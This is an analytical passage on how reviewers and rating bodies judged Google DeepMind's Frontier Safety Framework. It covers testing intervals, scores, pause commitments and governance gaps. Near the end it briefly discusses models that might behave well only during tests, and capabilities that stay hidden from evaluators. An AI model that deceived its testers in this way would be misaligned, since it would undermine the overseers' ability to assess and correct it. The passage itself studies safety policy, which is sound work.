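One criticism of Google DeepMind's safety policies before May 2024 was that they included no framework of this kind. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, scored the policies that AI companies had described to the British government. It gave Google DeepMind 75%, and the company lost points mainly on responsible capability scaling, for which it had not yet published a policy. Early reviewers welcomed version 1.0, which filled that gap, but doubted that it committed the company to much.

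### The first reviews

Reed Albergotti, who reported the launch for Semafor, was encouraged that the company was making progress on more scientific ways of examining its models. But he called the document "light on technical details" about the tests, and thought nobody really knew whether the technology was good enough for the framework to succeed. He was right about the lack of detail, as Google DeepMind had yet to define its early warning evaluations. Its March 2024 paper showed what sort of tests it ran, but readers couldn't tell which results would set off the alert.

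Zach Stein-Perlman was harsher, calling the framework weak and unambitious in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, reached the same verdict in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* after going through the text section by section. He still thought any framework was much better than none, because outsiders can criticise and improve a plan only if they can see it.

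Stein-Perlman noticed that the word "commit" never appears in version 1.0, and Mowshowitz repeated the point. The omission matters most for the testing schedule, which the company was only "aiming" to follow. Other provisions are firmer; for example, the company wrote that it "will formulate a response plan" when a model passes the early warning evaluations. But version 1.0 doesn't require the plan to contain anything specific, so almost any plan would keep the promise.

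Mowshowitz overstated one of the company's commitments. He wrote that it promised to halt development and deployment if a model reached a CCL before the safeguards were ready. The clause in version 1.0 applies earlier, once a model sets off the alert, and lets the company choose between a halt and additional protocols. Those protocols must ensure that no model reaches a CCL without appropriate security.

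The most damaging complaint was about safeguards. Mowshowitz wrote, "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans," and he couldn't work out what the company would do at any of its seven thresholds. His own answers ranged from security level 2 or 3 to deleting the model's weights.

Google DeepMind had already conceded this point by listing it as future work, along with several other gaps. The list is a fair reply to anyone who accuses the company of hiding the gaps. It is a weaker reply to the charge that the framework was unambitious, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed policies months earlier. (Mowshowitz had complaints about those too, including that Anthropic had yet to define its higher safety levels.)

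He also thought that most of the thresholds were alarmingly high. He compared several of them to a five-alarm fire, and pointed out that OpenAI would class a model at autonomy level 1 as "critical" and stop training it. A high threshold matters less if the company acts well before a model reaches it, which is the purpose of the safety buffer. But the framework didn't tie any safeguards to the alert, so nobody could tell whether the company would act early enough.

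Mowshowitz objected to the testing interval. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, while Anthropic had chosen fourfold and OpenAI twofold. He cited outside estimates that OpenAI's rule could require as many as eight rounds of tests between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Eight doublings make a 256-fold increase. Over the same range, Anthropic's rule would require four rounds and Google DeepMind's three, at 6, 36 and 216 times the starting compute.

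Testing less often requires a company to predict a model's abilities further ahead, though it isn't necessarily more dangerous, because the buffer is supposed to cover the whole interval between tests. Mowshowitz argued that all three companies assumed that capabilities grow smoothly with scale, and that the company with the largest gaps between tests relied on this assumption most. He also doubted that OpenAI would test as often as it had promised.

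Finally, he found it strange that persuasion was missing, since the company had tested Gemini 1.5 for it. He presumed that the company would add it, and in 2025 it did. One commenter on his review countered that research, autonomy and cyber capabilities were much more likely than persuasion to enable extreme risks over the next few years. The commenter guessed that Google DeepMind's safety team thought the same, which would explain the omission.

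### Comparisons and grades

In the December 2025 edition of its survey, METR checked the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has all nine, as do the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi. METR counts five types of threat in Google DeepMind's framework and three each in Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

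METR only recorded whether an element was present, so a vague provision counted as much as a strict one. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, looked at how much each provision requires. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, and a firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). The researchers judged only the published text of the frameworks and ignored research papers and test reports.

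Google DeepMind scored 20% overall and came fifth. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers called their standard aspirational, so its low score doesn't mean the framework is worthless. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

The breakdown is more useful than the total:

- **Risk identification: 22%.** Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four of the risk areas that the researchers suggested.
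- **Risk analysis: 21%.** The company says that CCLs correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define the terms, so nobody can tell how much risk it is willing to accept.
- **Risk treatment: 27%.** Its deployment safeguards tied for the highest score, but it listed them as measures it "may include".
- **Risk governance: 12%.** Only Magic and Cohere scored lower. The researchers found no commitment to an independent audit and little on how staff should escalate a problem.

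The researchers also praised the security levels, which the company ties to RAND's scale and justifies. Mowshowitz had complained most about the lack of such justification, and the company had largely supplied it for security.

Version 1.0 might also have scored better than its successors on testing frequency. The researchers gave Naver, a South Korean company, 90% on that measure for a rule that calls for tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Google DeepMind had published almost the same rule in May 2024 and dropped it in version 2.0.

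Vague wording has become a bigger problem since 2024, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. According to SaferAI's researchers, a violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to update its safeguards "if deemed necessary", a phrase the researchers quote from Google DeepMind.

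The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their policies, with safety frameworks as one of six areas. In July 2025 the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a D+ for its framework. That grade rose to a C+ in the December 2025 edition and fell to a C in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June 2026.

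| Assessor | Published | Version of the framework | Grade for the framework | Grade for the company overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | July 2025 | 2.0 | D+ | C- (1.76 of 4.3) |
| SaferAI | December 2025 | 3.0 | 20% | Not graded |
| Future of Life Institute | December 2025 | 3.0 | C+ | C (2.08 of 4.3) |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | 3.1 | C | C (2.01 of 4.3) |

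The framework versions listed for the Future of Life Institute are those in force when each edition came out. SaferAI's researchers quote wording on misalignment that matches version 3.0. None of these grades applies to version 1.0, the only version that credits Shevlane.

The rise in the grade in late 2025 fits the changes in version 3.0, which added manipulation as a risk and covered internal use more widely. The fall in 2026 is harder to explain from the text, because version 3.1 raised the security standard for misuse and started tracking some risks earlier. The fall may mean little, since each grade is an average of personal judgements and the reviewers choose their own weights. The reviewers also had a new complaint, about pausing, which concerned the company's promises more than its safeguards.

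SaferAI's researchers rated Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers rated it well below. SaferAI's researchers attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, which were more explicit in some parts of Meta's policy. This suggests that Google DeepMind scores better when assessors consider its research and testing as well as its written policy.

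Both assessors found the same weakness in governance. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that it was still unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended an independent audit, an executive risk officer and measurable thresholds. The assessors used very different methods, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistake, though both rely heavily on what the company chooses to publish.

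### Has Google kept to it?

The clearest dispute is over whether Google DeepMind still promises to pause. A Future of Life Institute reviewer said in 2026 that the company had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework, and the institute urged it to reverse the "backsliding". The institute made similar criticisms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Other assessors read the commitment differently. A few months earlier, METR had counted Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. SaferAI's researchers gave the company no more than 25% for its policy on halting, because they wanted a clear and binding commitment. These findings can both be true, since a company can set conditions for halting and still keep the decision to itself.

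The reviewer's charge also overstates the original promise. Later versions may have weakened it, but even version 1.0 did not give the company an unconditional duty to stop.

The institute reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. But it adds that all such statements from AI companies depend on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time. A framework of this kind is supposed to make a company stop because of its own test results, even if it stops alone, and a company that holds this position won't do that.

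Critics also objected that Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 before publishing safety documentation for it. This didn't clearly break the framework. SaferAI's researchers found that even version 3.0 doesn't commit Google to publishing test results and states only an aim to inform governments in serious cases. They also warned that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company does more or less than it has written down.

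### Which criticisms also apply to the 2023 proposal?

Neither Albergotti nor Mowshowitz mentions Shevlane, and METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute treat the framework as the company's policy, not as any individual's work. Some of their criticism also applies to Shevlane's proposal, because it relies on the same kind of test as the framework. Shevlane and his colleagues had anticipated much of that criticism in a section on limitations.

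They warned, for example, that nobody can foresee every path to extreme harm, especially with a highly capable model that might find strategies of its own. Mowshowitz likewise objected that all three companies' frameworks left out "unknown unknowns". The problem remained in 2025, when SaferAI's researchers gave none of the twelve companies more than 10% on its process for finding new types of risk.

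A test can also miss an ability that the model has. The 2023 paper gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better on some problems when prompted to reason in steps. A dangerous capability could stay hidden in the same way until after a model's release. Version 1.0 allows for foreseeable improvements, but this helps only if the testers foresee them.

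Deception is a harder problem. A model might behave well only during tests, so the proposal advised developers not to rely on behaviour alone. Albergotti ended his report with a related doubt from critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who question whether people could recognise a superintelligent model quickly enough to make a difference.

The risk also depends on things outside the model. A model may become more dangerous when someone connects it to a tool that didn't exist when it was tested, or society may turn out to be less resilient than expected. SaferAI's researchers gave Google DeepMind 50% for taking outside information into account, the highest score of the twelve companies. Ten of the twelve got 10% or less.

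Shevlane and his co-authors warned last that developers could trust the results too much and release a dangerous model with a false sense of security. In July 2025 one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that companies usually fail to explain how a test relates to the risk it is meant to measure. Without that explanation, readers can easily take too much from a reassuring result. The paper describes evaluation as necessary but not sufficient, so these objections count against the proposal only if a developer uses it without other precautions.

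Critics also objected to Google DeepMind's commitments, citing discretionary wording, missing audits and the unclear power to stop a deployment. Better tests wouldn't fix these faults, which lie in how the company chose to bind itself. The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" had called for outside audits, and it also suggested an internal evaluation team that would be independent of the people building the models and report directly to the company's leaders. It advised developers not to promise customers or investors a release date, so that a bad test result could still delay a model.
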